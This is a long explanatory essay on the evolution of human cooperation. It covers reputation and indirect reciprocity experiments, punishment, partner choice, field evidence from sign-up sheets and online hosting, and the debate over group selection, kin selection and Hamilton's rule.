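In 2006, Bettina Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski combined a public goods game in which people could fine each other with a helping game in which they could build a reputation. According to the review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, people punished much less when they could also build reputations. They aimed most of the remaining fines at free riders, who were punished most harshly under this combination. Participants who could choose preferred having both options, and the combination made cooperation more efficient.

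The drop in punishment fits the prediction that people will refuse help rather than punish when they can, but participants' preference for keeping the option to punish fits it less well. Some free riders may not have cared enough about their reputations, or participants may have liked having a threat in reserve.

*Indirect reward and punishment* (Bownds, 2009) describes an experiment by Aljaž Ule and colleagues that supports the second explanation. The experiment paired 140 anonymous participants at random for 100 rounds, so each was the donor about half the time. Participants who ignored recipients' past kindness earned the most when donors could not punish people who had been unkind to others. When punishment was possible, participants who rewarded kindness earned the most, even though people seldom punished and those who did earned little. Punishment therefore helped kind people more than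 it helped the punishers, and the second-order problem remained.

In 2016, Junhui Wu, Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange compared gossip with punishment in public goods games, and their results favour reputation. The chance to gossip raised contributions more than the chance to punish did, and it left people better off. This is compatible with the experiment by Ule and colleagues, where donors already knew something about recipients' past behaviour, so punishment supplemented reputation rather than replacing it.

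Disapproval alone seems weaker than costly punishment. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports a difference in favour of fines, although it also notes that punishers risk injury, retaliation and lost relationships. But telling people off differs from refusing to help them, and in the reputation models disapproval matters because it changes what people do next.

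Outside student laboratories, people also punish those with bad reputations. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* describes games in four rural Colombian communities, where residents could pay to reduce another person's money. In three communities, residents more often punished people with a reputation for selfishness, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.84. The fourth, in the highlands, showed no clear link, but its residents took more from selfish people in a separate game. These correlations don't show that cooperation would fail if people could only refuse to help.

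### Punishing to look trustworthy

A good reputation could also make punishing worthwhile. Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, argue that bystanders who punish selfishness show others that they would make reliable partners. This works only if trustworthy people lose less by punishing. Suppose being chosen as a partner is worth 1 and, before counting this benefit, punishing brings a net loss of 0.5 for trustworthy people and 1.5 for people who plan to cheat. Only trustworthy people then gain by punishing, so others have good reason to trust punishers. Jordan and colleagues suggest that the losses differ because some people benefit more from lasting relationships and a good reputation, and so gain more both from being trustworthy and from deterring harm to others.

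They tested this with a two-stage online game. In the first stage, participants could pay to punish someone who had treated a stranger selfishly. In the second, another participant decided how much money to entrust to each first-stage participant, who then decided how much to return. People entrusted more to those who had punished, and the punishers did return more.

This is one possible solution to the second-order free-rider problem, because people who leave punishing to others are trusted less. It depends on observers approving of the punishment and having no better evidence of who is trustworthy. When participants in the first stage could also help the victim, they punished less, and observers paid less attention to whether they had punished. Similarly, Raihani and Bshary found in 2015 that people rewarded bystanders who punished, but rewarded those who helped even more.

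## Do people use reputation as the models assume?

The norms that keep cooperation stable work only if people act on each other's reputations and consider the recipient when they judge a refusal to help. Experimenters have found good evidence that people favour those who have helped others. It is less clear whether observers excuse justified refusals, or whether indirect reciprocity explains much of what people do outside the laboratory.

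### Helping people with a good record

Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski ran the best-known early test in 2000, with 80 Swiss students in eight groups of ten. As Milinski describes it in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, everyone played six rounds under a pseudonym, once as donor and once as recipient in each round. Donors could pay 2 francs to give the recipient 4, and they saw every choice the recipient had made as a donor. The students knew that the people they helped could not pay them back directly. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had better records on average than those who got nothing. Students who seldom gave helped only recipients with very good records.

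In *Social status and group norms* (2006), the economists Ingrid Seinen and Arthur Schram found the same preference in a longer game. But in both experiments, a donor's choice also went onto the donor's own record, so someone who helped a recipient with a good record may have wanted to reward that person or just to look generous before the next round.

### Helping in order to look good

In 2009 Dirk Engelmann and Urs Fischbacher separated the desire to reward kindness from the desire to build a good reputation. At any time, only half the participants in their helping game had a record that others could see. The other half had nothing to gain by helping, yet they still favoured recipients with good records, so some people reward kindness even when it brings them no advantage. But participants helped considerably more while their own record was public. Those who helped strategically earned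 more than those who did not, and those who ignored recipients' records earned more than those who rewarded good ones.

These earnings fit Leimar and Hammerstein's objection that image scoring gives donors a reason to protect their own record but none to check the recipient's. The experiment therefore shows that people practise indirect reciprocity but may not gain from it.

Milinski's review describes another way to test for strategic helping. Groups of six played a public goods game in which each participant had two pseudonyms. Only one of these was also used in a helping game, where others could reward the participant with help or refuse it. Ten groups played ten rounds under the name used in both games and then five under the other name, and ten more groups did the reverse. In both orders, participants contributed much more under the name used in both games.

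In a related experiment, groups alternated between the public goods game and the helping game for 16 rounds under the same pseudonyms. Contributions to the common good stayed at their high starting level, and people who had not contributed received less help in the next round of the helping game. When participants learned that only public goods rounds remained, contributions collapsed. These results are close to Panchanathan and Boyd's model, in which people refuse private help to those who shirk in a group effort. Their model could not explain how the link between the two activities begins. The students linked the games even though only the pseudonyms connected them, but they had grown up in a society where such links were already common.

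People also seem to treat gossip with some care. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that people find gossip more credible when it comes from several independent sources, and that they consider how the gossiper is connected to the person being discussed.

In such games played by language models, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (*Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, 2026) found that public gossip increased cooperation between models that never met the same partner twice. Without gossip, GPT-4o mini still helped in 36 per cent of encounters, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped. The results therefore depend heavily on the model and do not show how people behave.

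### Do people excuse justified refusal?

A preference for people with good records is compatible with image scoring, simple standing and stern judging. To tell image scoring from standing, Milinski and colleagues (2001) ran 16 rounds of a game in 23 groups, each with six ordinary participants and a planted player who had secret instructions never to help. Under image scoring, anyone who refuses to help the planted player loses reputation, while under standing the refusal is justified and leaves their reputation intact.

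The other participants later refused these refusers almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. The refusers seem to have expected this, because they made up for it by refusing other people less often. Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels obtained similar results in 2005, according to Milinski's review, though people in their experiment helped more when they also had information about the recipient's previous partners.

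Milinski thinks people may use scores because standing depends on information they often lack in daily life. To judge whether Ben's refusal was justified, Ann may have to trace a chain of earlier refusals, and she may be unable to decide if she doesn't know about one of them. But if Ben has helped 15 times more often than he has refused, Ann can miss several of his acts and still see that he is generous. This cannot fully explain the 2001 results, because those participants had watched every round. They may have been following a habit from situations in which they knew less.

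Later experiments found that people do care about the reasons for a refusal. In *Reputation based cooperation* (Swakman and colleagues, 2016), donors could pay to learn the context of a recipient's past choices, and they used that information to decide whom to help. People who refuse for a good reason also seem to worry that others will misunderstand. In an experiment that Ohtsubo describes in *Costly reputation maintenance behavior is a building block of human cooperation*, participants could give something up to signal good intentions, and they did so more often after refusing an uncooperative partner than a cooperative one. Others tended to help those who had signalled.

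### Neither good nor bad

The studies so far inferred people's norms from whom they helped. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked people directly. Three groups of 200 Japanese adults rated a donor who helped or refused someone with a good or bad reputation. One group read about a restaurant worker whom a colleague asks to take over a night shift, another about a neighbour whom someone asks for personal advice, and the third about a player in a giving game. Ratings could run from 3 to 15, with a midpoint of 9. The medians were:

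| What the donor did | Night shift | Personal advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good person | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helped a bad person | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad person | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refused a good person | 6 | 6 | 8 |

People approved of helping a bad person almost as much as helping a good one, which is hard to reconcile with stern judging. The median rating for justified refusal was exactly at the midpoint every time, and the ratings formed a single peak in the centre, so most participants seem to have withheld judgement. If half had used image scoring and half simple standing, the average would also have been near the middle, but the ratings would have formed two peaks, one low and one high.

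Such ratings can still support discrimination. Suppose, as a rough guide, that they translate into a chance of getting a good name, which rises steadily from zero at a rating of 3 to one at a rating of 15. In the night-shift story, helping instead of refusing then raises this chance by 7/12 if the recipient is good and by 3/12 if the recipient is bad. Among discriminators a good name is worth b, so Glynatsi and colleagues' theorem says that people do best to help the good and refuse the bad if

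7b/12 > c > 3b/12.

The benefit b must therefore be between about 1.7 and 4 times the cost c. If it is smaller, even helping good people is not worthwhile, and if it is larger, people do better to help everyone. For the giving game, the range is 4 to 6 times. With b = 3 and c = 1, discrimination would be stable under the night-shift ratings but not under those from the game. Even where discrimination is stable, mixed judgements reduce cooperation, because only three quarters of people would have a good name at any time under the night-shift ratings.

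### A reputation with three levels

In all three stories, participants knew nothing about the donor's earlier reputation. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, added it. They collected 1,850 responses in Japan, each to one of 18 versions of a story about swapping night shifts. Donor and recipient could each have a good reputation, a bad one or none that participants knew of, which they treated as neutral. The ratings fell into three clusters, which give this rule for the donor's new reputation:

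| Donor's reputation before | Helps anyone | Refuses a bad person | Refuses a neutral or good person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Neutral |
| Neutral | Good | Neutral | Bad |
| Bad | Neutral | Bad | Bad |

Helping someone raises the helper's reputation by one level unless it is already good. Refusing to help lowers the refuser's reputation by one level unless it is already bad, but refusing a bad person leaves it unchanged. This helps explain why earlier experiments disagreed. People with a good reputation can keep it when they refuse a bad person, as the stable norms require, but newcomers cannot earn a good reputation that way.

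The rule is a three-level version of standing, one of the leading eight norms. It meets the condition that Schmid and colleagues found important when observers disagree, because people who refuse to help cannot gain a good reputation by refusing each other. That makes it a more promising norm than image scoring, although people's answers to a story about a restaurant may differ from how they treat a colleague.

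Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki also simulated the rule with b = 3, c = 1 and public assessment. When help failed 2 per cent of the time and 2 per cent of players were random newcomers, most of the population came to help everyone except players with a bad reputation, and cooperation was nearly complete. With 5 per cent failures and 1 per cent newcomers, the population got stuck helping only players with a neutral reputation. These players lose reputation when they refuse good players and gain it when they help neutral ones, so reputations spread evenly over the three levels and players help in only about a third of encounters.

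The model also leaves out donors who consider their own reputation. In a population that helps good and neutral people alike, someone could refuse to help whenever their own reputation is good and help whenever it is neutral. Their reputation would never become bad, so they would always receive help but give it only half the time. Over one turn in each role, they would earn 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 on average, while everyone else earned 2. Their deliberate refusals would look like occasional mistakes, and a gradual rule would forgive them just the same.

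These experiments asked only about donors. In some of Murase and Hilbe's models, the recipient's reputation changes too, so someone who is refused help may regain a good reputation. We can't tell from ratings of the donor whether people think this way. The participants were also Japanese, and may judge refusals differently from people elsewhere. García and Traulsen point out that most models assume a single shared norm, although experiments show that people's norms vary.

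### Signing up in public

A large field experiment on reputation took place in California, where an electricity company wanted customers to let it cut back their air conditioning when demand was unusually high. This helps prevent blackouts for everyone but inconveniences those who take part. Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, posted sign-up sheets in shared areas, usually by the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and unit number, and others for a code that neighbours could not identify. The share of residents who signed up was:

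| | Code only | Name and unit number |
|---|---|---|
| All residents in the main experiment | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| Apartments | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Houses | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Residents whose letters did not mention the public benefit | 6.1% | 8.6% |

Putting names on the sign-up sheet nearly tripled participation, while a $25 payment, the company's earlier policy, made hardly any difference. Names had a larger effect on owners than on renters, and on people in apartments than on other residents. The more affected groups probably cared more about their neighbours' opinion. Owners expect to stay longer, and people in apartments run into each other more often and had sign-up sheets in more conspicuous places.

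The last row of the table is weak evidence that people feared their neighbours' disapproval. Yoeli and colleagues predicted that names would matter less if letters did not describe the scheme as a public good. Names did appear to matter less, but this was because twice as many residents signed with a code when the letter left out the public benefit. About the same share signed under their own names with either letter. The result was also not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

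Bshary and Raihani (2017), in *Helping in humans and other animals*, raise the more basic objection that indirect reciprocity requires others to reward a good reputation, while the experiment shows only that people want one. Nobody recorded whether people who signed up later received more help from their neighbours. The participants may have hoped for better friends or wanted to avoid embarrassment. The effect was also unusually large. The meta-analysis *Does observability affect prosociality?* found that being watched increases helpful behaviour only slightly on average, though the effect varies with the circumstances.

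### Strangers who reward strangers

Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, tested whether people who help others are more likely to receive help. They used an online community with 5.5 million members, who provide travellers with a free service that takes some effort. They created profiles for fictional travellers that differed only in whether the traveller had provided the service to others, and sent 189 requests to members around the world. Members accepted 28 per cent of requests from travellers who had provided the service and 13 per cent of the rest.

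The difference appeared for Dutch men, Dutch women and Israeli men, but not for Israeli women, although each comparison involved only a few dozen requests. Van Apeldoorn and Schram found no sign of upstream reciprocity, because members who had received more help were no more likely to accept requests. But their measure of help received was crude, as it relied on references left by people who had provided the service.

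This is better evidence for indirect reciprocity than the sign-up sheets, because members gave up time to help a stranger. But a traveller who has hosted strangers may also seem more trustworthy, or more likely to return the favour if the member visits. Van Apeldoorn and Schram tried to limit differences in trust by giving every profile references from people who called the traveller a good person. They could not rule out that members hoped for something in return.

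### Online sellers and medieval merchants

Many traders benefit from a good reputation, but the people who reward them for it usually benefit too. In 2006 Paul Resnick and colleagues reported an experiment in which an established eBay dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8 per cent more for lots sold under his usual name. They were presumably paying to lower their own risk of a bad purchase, rather than making a sacrifice to reward him for treating earlier customers well.

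A record of this kind is useful only if it is hard to fake, and Takács and colleagues warn that some people buy reputations they have not earned. Dishonest sellers have good reason to buy a false record if it costs less than the extra money it brings in, and customers then have less reason to trust any record.

The most disputed historical case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and relied on agents in distant ports. The economic historian Avner Greif argued from their surviving letters that they kept agents honest through a collective boycott, in which all the merchants refused to hire an agent who had cheated one of them. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie replied in 2012 that none of Greif's examples shows such a boycott, and that the merchants used courts to enforce their agreements. They accepted that some traders used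 reputation as an informal sanction. Greif defended his reading of the letters.

Even if Greif is right, his merchants did not need to sacrifice anything to punish a cheat. An agent whom nobody else would hire had less to lose by cheating again, so each merchant had a selfish reason to avoid him. A discriminator in the donation game also saves c by refusing to help someone with a bad name, but gives up c to help someone with a good one, whereas a merchant profited from hiring an honest agent.

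### Cleaner fish

The best-known animal evidence also involves a choice of partner. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger reef fish, called clients, but prefer the mucus that protects the clients' skin. Clients visibly jolt when a cleaner bites them. In 2006 Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter reported that cleaners cooperate more when other fish are watching. According to Bshary and Raihani, this benefits cleaners because clients that arrive while a cleaner is at work invite it to inspect them only if it is behaving well. Clients with access to several cleaning stations can also switch to another after a bite.

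A cleaner therefore has something like a reputation, without gossip and probably without much thought on either side. But the watching client gets a better cleaning for itself, and gives nothing up to reward the cleaner for treating another fish well. Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, in *The benefits of being seen to help others*, know of no clear case of indirect reciprocity in animals other than humans, and think partner choice explains the known examples better. Other animals do learn by watching. Song sparrows, for instance, distrust neighbours they have seen behave aggressively towards others.

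### Choosing generous people as partners

Roberts and colleagues apply the same argument to people. Suppose Ann sees Ben help a stranger and chooses him as a partner for a series of exchanges that lasts ten rounds on average. If each act of help gives the recipient b = 3 and costs the helper c = 1, Ann and Ben each earn 20 on average when both use tit-for-tat, so both gain from Ben's reputation. Under indirect reciprocity, Ann would give up 1 to give Ben 3 and get nothing back from him.

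Ben's help is useful to Ann only if she can learn something about him from it. A person who means to cheat can also help a stranger in public, win a tit-for-tat partner and then refuse to help that partner. That would earn the cheat 3, while someone who means to cooperate can expect 20. If the public act means giving up more than 3 but less than 20, it is worthwhile only for the cooperator, so Ann can trust it. Roberts and colleagues stress that signals like this are reliable because some people gain more from them than others, not simply because they require a sacrifice. The signal is less reliable if cheats can use it repeatedly. A cheat who exploited seven partners after one generous act would earn 21, so either news of the cheating has to spread or partners have to keep asking for new evidence.

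Help can also signal ability instead of intentions. Someone who gives away a lot of food shows that they can get plenty of it, which may attract allies or mates. A gift can send this signal even if it isn't useful. In public goods games where the group gets the good once contributions reach a fixed total, people sometimes keep contributing when more money makes no difference. Indirect reciprocity cannot easily explain this, because it rewards people for benefits that others receive.

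Partner choice could also remove the main problem with image scoring, which is that discriminators lose reputation when they refuse bad recipients. In the model in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, donors who can choose their recipients can avoid this problem by giving to someone with a good record, which keeps their own record good without their having to refuse anyone. If people usually choose whom to help, simple scores may work better in daily life than in models that pair people at random.

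### Which predictions differ

The two explanations make several different predictions, which Roberts and colleagues set out:

| | Indirect reciprocity | Partner choice |
|---|---|---|
| Does rewarding a helper require a sacrifice? | Yes | No |
| What is the reward based on? | What the helper has done | What the helper is likely to offer in future |
| Must the original help benefit someone? | Yes | No |
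| Should people compete to be more generous? | No | Yes |

The last prediction has the most support. In experiments, people give more when others can see their contributions, and even more when they know those others will later choose partners. The biggest contributors then get more profitable partnerships. In 2015, Nichola Raihani and Sarah Smith found a similar pattern in online fundraising. When a man made a large donation to an attractive woman's appeal, other men tended to respond with large donations too. Neither image scoring nor simple standing would predict this, because under those rules any act of help earns the same credit.

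However, people sometimes conceal their good deeds or avoid helping in public, perhaps because obvious generosity looks calculated. They also do not always choose the most cooperative person available as an ally. Roberts and colleagues accept both points. A signalling account can explain modesty if observers distrust people who advertise their kindness, but then it no longer simply predicts that people will show off.

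In the most direct comparison, a 2013 experiment by Karolina Sylwester and Gilbert Roberts, partner choice gave people a stronger incentive to build a reputation than indirect reciprocity did. This does not show that people ignore the weaker incentive. Engelmann and Fischbacher's participants rewarded good records when they could gain neither a partner nor a better reputation.

Bshary and Raihani reply to results like these that people may be following feelings that normally help them find good partners, and that in the laboratory they can act on those feelings only by handing over money. With b = 3, c = 1 and partnerships that last ten rounds on average, small kindnesses to strangers are worthwhile if more than one in 21 leads to a partnership. A person with that habit would reward good strangers in an experiment even after learning that they would never meet again. This explanation is plausible,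 but it makes partner choice hard to refute, since almost any generous act in a one-off game could be a misplaced attempt to start a partnership.

Roberts and colleagues also doubt that indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation in large, mobile societies, because people who will never meet again are unlikely to know each other's reputations. This objection is good where reputation depends on memory and gossip, but weaker on websites that keep public records, such as those of the travellers in Van Apeldoorn and Schram's experiment. A new version of the experiment could separate the two explanations by having some travellers mention that they were about to move somewhere too small to host anyone. If members helped these travellers less, the members were probably looking for someone who could repay them. If a record of past hosting still doubled a traveller's chances, indirect reciprocity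 would be the better explanation.

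## Is group selection a separate explanation, and is it needed for large-scale cooperation?

Biologists disagree about whether group selection is a different process from kin selection or just another way of adding up the same births. They also disagree about whether competition between groups actually shaped how people cooperate. Settling the first question would leave the second open, because whether groups fought, split and copied one another doesn't depend on what biologists call the result.

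### One change, two accounts

In the earlier example, there are two groups of 100, one with 90 per cent helpers and the other with 10 per cent, and b = 3 and c = 1. The overall share of helpers rises from 50 to 61.5 per cent in one generation. In the group account, this rise is the gain from selection between groups minus a smaller loss from selection within them.

The relatedness account starts from individuals. Most helpers live in the first group, so a random member of a helper's group is a helper with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For a refuser the probability is 0.18. The difference, 0.64, is r, and it is also F, the share of the variance that lies between groups. Hamilton's rule then gives rb − c = 0.92. Multiplying by p(1 − p) = 0.25 and dividing by the average of two offspring each gives the same rise of 11.5 points:

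| Account | Gain | Loss | Change in the share of helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups: selection between them, selection within them | +16.0 | −4.5 | +11.5 |
| Relatedness: benefit (rb), cost (c) | +24.0 | −12.5 | +11.5 |

The gain is smaller in the group account because a group's output is already net of what its helpers gave up.

West and colleagues trace this equivalence between group and kin selection to Hamilton's 1975 paper, among others, and know of no model or example that can be explained by group selection but not by kin selection. They use "kin selection" broadly, to cover any association between carriers of a gene, whereas Hamilton preferred to keep the term for relatives. *Price's equation made clear* concludes that the long debate was "largely over nothing".

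If the accounts always agree, choosing between them is a matter of convenience. West and colleagues prefer relatedness because its models are easier to build and test, and because it separates help that benefits the helper from help that benefits only the helper's relatives. The group account can hide that difference because it describes weak altruism as opposed by individual selection, even though contributing leaves the contributor better off.

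### When costs and benefits do not add up

In 2010 Nowak, the mathematical biologist Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness in the journal *Nature*, writing that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". Woodford (2019) recounts in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* that the article was especially divisive because Wilson had once been a leading supporter of Hamilton's theory. In one reply, 137 signatories maintained that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection.

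Both sides can be right, because they define costs and benefits differently. Suppose full siblings hunt in pairs. Hunting costs each hunter 1. If both hunt, each gains 1.5, but a lone hunter catches nothing. A hunter's sibling also hunts with probability 0.5 + 0.5p, where p is the share of the population that hunts, so hunting spreads if

1.5(0.5 + 0.5p) > 1,

which means that p must exceed one third. No fixed b and c in rb > c can reproduce this, since a rule with fixed numbers gives the same answer at every p. The alternative is to fit a straight line to the data on who had how many offspring, and to call its slopes b and c:

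| Share who hunt | Fitted b | Fitted c | rb | Hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.28 | Declines |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 | Spreads |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.48 | Spreads |

The fitted rule gives the correct direction every time. But its fitted cost, c, falls from 0.45 to 0.05, although hunting costs every hunter 1 throughout. Okasha and Martens found a similar mismatch between the fitted cost of a social act and the cost an experiment would measure.

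Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent*, used this kind of problem to argue against the equivalence claim. They found that the usual translation into inclusive fitness failed for a simple model of group selection. They were criticising Queller (1992), who had argued in *Quantitative genetics, inclusive fitness, and group selection* that group selection models are no more general than inclusive fitness. *Queller’s separation condition explained and defended* replies that the critics did not analyse their model as Queller intended. Even if the critics are right, their result doesn't make group selection the better account of the hunting siblings. One can split the change into between-pair and within-pair parts, but those parts also vary with p.

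Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, separates kin selection from Hamilton's rule, which the debate had conflated. Kin selection is a process in which relatives meet more often than they would by chance, and Hamilton's rule is a formula that may or may not describe it. The simple formula fails for the siblings, even though they are a case of kin selection. It works for unrelated helpers who find each other, which is not kin selection, if costs and benefits are additive.

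A more general formula followed. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, starts with a model of how an individual's offspring depend on its own behaviour and its partner's, and gives each effect its own benefit and its own relatedness. With one effect for being helped and another for helping each other, the rule is

r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ > c.

Here r₁ is ordinary relatedness and r₂ = r + (1 − r)p. For the siblings, b₁ is 0, b₂ is 1.5 and c is 1, which gives the condition above. The costs and benefits now stay fixed, and only r₂ changes with the population. If b₂ is 0, the formula reduces to Hamilton's. Van Veelen concludes that, because the fitted version of Hamilton's rule can't fail, biologists should ask which version suits a particular behaviour instead of whether the rule holds.

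This largely resolves the dispute about generality, but the formula has only a modest use. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, points out that anyone who fits b and c to a generation's births already knows whether the trait spread. The new rule also describes a change without predicting it, though its description is more informative.

Defenders of the older theory reply that it works well as an approximation. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, apply it to small departures from average behaviour and let the fitted effects depend on that average. They were answering a newer criticism by Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions about what the calculation should leave out. Suppose two animals pair up, and one must help while the other has two offspring. Fromhage and Jennions read Hamilton as excluding all offspring that depend on a partner's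 help. The breeder would then score 0 and the helper 2r, which wrongly favours helping. Wild and West say the calculation should leave out only help that departs from the population average, so the breeder's offspring are still counted.

The disagreement over insect colonies has narrowed. According to Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, the critics now say only that when relatedness is high and constant, other factors decide which species evolve sterile workers. Queller and colleagues answer that this already follows from Hamilton's rule.

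### Is reciprocity a kind of relatedness?

The fitted version of Hamilton's rule covers every case of natural selection, even when r is zero, as *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes. So it can take in reciprocity too. One way is to let r stand for any association between giving help and receiving it. If tit-for-tat players make up a share x of the population and all the rest refuse, a tit-for-tat player helps in a share x + (1 − x)(1 − w) of rounds, and receives help in wx more of them than a refuser does. Dividing the extra help received by the help given yields

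r = wx/[x + (1 − x)(1 − w)].

With w = 0.9, this "relatedness" between strangers is 0.08 when one player in 100 uses tit-for-tat, 0.82 when half do and 0.9 when everyone does. It passes one third when one player in 18 does, which is the tipping point from the repeated game. The number is correct but explains little, because calculating it requires everything already in the theory of reciprocity. By contrast, full siblings are related by one half however many helpers there are, and a biologist can measure that without knowing who helps whom.

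West and colleagues instead keep genetic relatedness at zero and count the returned help as a direct benefit to the helper. This is more natural, but it groups reciprocity, reputation and punishment together. Helpers can benefit directly under both image scoring and stern judging, so this classification doesn't explain why image scoring collapses and stern judging lasts.

Cultural norms are harder to classify. Van Veelen suggests that two people who learned a norm from the same source resemble kin, because both have copies of the same original. When people are instead alike because they seek out others with the same norm, calling that kin selection would stretch the term further.

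### Which stable norm wins

Reputation, like punishment, can stabilise bad norms as well as good ones, including a norm under which everyone refuses to help. If neighbouring groups have settled on different norms, competition between them could decide which norms spread. Selection within groups would do little to oppose this, because people who abandon a stable norm do worse than others in their group.

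Pacheco, Santos and Chalub modelled such a contest in the 2006 paper that gave stern judging its name. Each tribe had one of the 16 second-order assessment rules as its norm, and all its members used it to judge each other. Within a tribe, action rules that earned more became more common. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict. The tribe with the higher average payoff was more likely to win, and the loser's norm moved towards the winner's. Tribes whose norms supported little help earned little and tended to lose. Over many conflicts, stern judging was the most successful norm.

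This is one reason a norm that benefits everyone might replace one that doesn't, without anyone designing it. But the model assumes that the members of each tribe already share a norm and agree about reputations, so it doesn't explain how a new norm spreads through its first tribe. Assuming agreement also leaves out the main weakness of stern judging, which is that members who formed their opinions separately would help only half the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, their average payoff would be 1 instead of 2, and they could lose to a tribe with a more tolerant norm or more gossip.

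### Repetition and competition together

People often help strangers in experiments even when they know they will never meet again. Some researchers think this tendency evolved because our ancestors nearly always did meet again, while others attribute it to competition between ancestral groups. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) argue that the two explanations work only in combination.

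In their game, each player starts every round with an endowment of 1. The first player can pass any part of it to the second, who can then pass back any part of theirs, and the recipient gets double the amount sent. A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer. Escalating players return more than they received, where possible, and de-escalating players return less. "Ambiguous" players return more than a small transfer but less than a large one.

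Ambiguous players destroy cooperation when there is repetition but no competition. Suppose everybody escalates and passes on the full endowment, earning 2 per round. Some players give 0.2 plus 0.8 of what they last received, and others give 0.6 plus 0.4 of it. While everyone gives everything, the two rules produce the same behaviour, so their shares of the population drift. In a long game, an ambiguous player who gives 0.3 plus 0.4 of what it last received earns about 1.74 per round against the first rule but 2.07 against the second. It can therefore invade once the population has drifted towards the second, more forgiving rule. In Efferson and colleagues' simulations, de-escalating players then replaced the ambiguous ones, and transfers dwindled. Playing 1,000 rounds instead of 100, or quadrupling transfers instead of doubling them, made little difference.

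Competition without repetition also failed in most conditions. The simulated groups had 24 members, of whom 8 or 16 moved to other groups each generation. Cooperation evolved only if three things were true at once:

- Only 8 members moved.
- Even small differences in resources decided which group won.
- People moved before playing the game, not after it, so that they didn't carry the gains from cooperation to rival groups.

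Competition also did less when a winning group went on to face its own offshoots, which were just as cooperative.

When the simulations combined repetition with competition between groups, cooperation within groups often lasted under conditions where neither was enough by itself. Groups of escalating players were richer and won more contests, which offset the damage from drift. Only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies lay between groups, whereas unconditional help with b equal to twice c would need 50 per cent, by the condition F > c/b. Such small differences between groups were enough because repetition had already made cooperation nearly stable within them.

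The claim that repetition alone always fails is less secure. In Nowak's recent simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, large populations sustained almost full cooperation without competition between groups. His players could only help or refuse, while those in Efferson and colleagues' simulations could also help a little, and the simulations differ in other ways too. Until someone varies these features one at a time, it will be hard to tell which result is more general.

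Efferson and colleagues also ran a single-round version of their game with Ngenika and Perepka people in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. First movers gave much more to members of their own group. Second movers escalated with their own group and de-escalated with the other, as the combined model predicts.

This supports the combined explanation only if one already accepts the simulations. If repetition alone could sustain cooperation, people used to repeated dealings within their group and brief ones outside it would behave the same way. They could also have learned this behavior during their own lives.

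### Can individual advantage do the work?

Competition between groups can also make helping worthwhile for the helper. West and colleagues illustrate this with a public goods game in which the richer of two groups reproduces more. Suppose six players each have one unit, and one contributes it to produce three units that all six share equally. The contributor ends with half a unit and the others with one and a half each. The group now has eight units, against six in a rival group where nobody contributes. If success depends on a member's share of the group's resources and on how well the group does, the contributor does better than the members of the rival group as long as losing groups reproduce less than 37.5 per cent as well as winning ones. In that case contributing is in the contributor's own interest, even though it looks like a sacrifice within the group.

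People seem to respond quickly to incentives from competition between groups. In the experiment reported in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, such competition greatly raised contributions in one-shot public goods games. It also raised average earnings, which fines often lower.

Krasnow and colleagues go further and leave out competition between groups. Their simulated players had two inherited tendencies, one to contribute and one to punish those who didn't. Punishing cost the punisher 1 and the target only 0.9, so it could not succeed just by harming rivals. But anyone who had been punished contributed from then on whenever that punisher was in the group, and punishers gained from these extra contributions. When they removed the players' memory of who had punished them, punishment almost vanished.

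A little punishment was enough because players shared the work. In a group of 25, a free rider has a 92 per cent chance of being punished if each of the other 24 members punishes one time in ten. Cooperation exceeded 90 per cent in some groups of 20, where players punished only about a tenth of free riders.

The conditions were favourable, though. Each contribution cost 1 and gave all 20 members, including the contributor, 0.8, so its net cost was 0.2 and its total benefit was 16. With the earlier examples' b = 3 shared among 20 people, the net cost would be 0.85. Players also couldn't punish contributors. The simulations therefore show that individuals can gain by enforcing a useful norm, but not why groups enforce useful norms more often than harmful ones, which competition between groups is supposed to explain.

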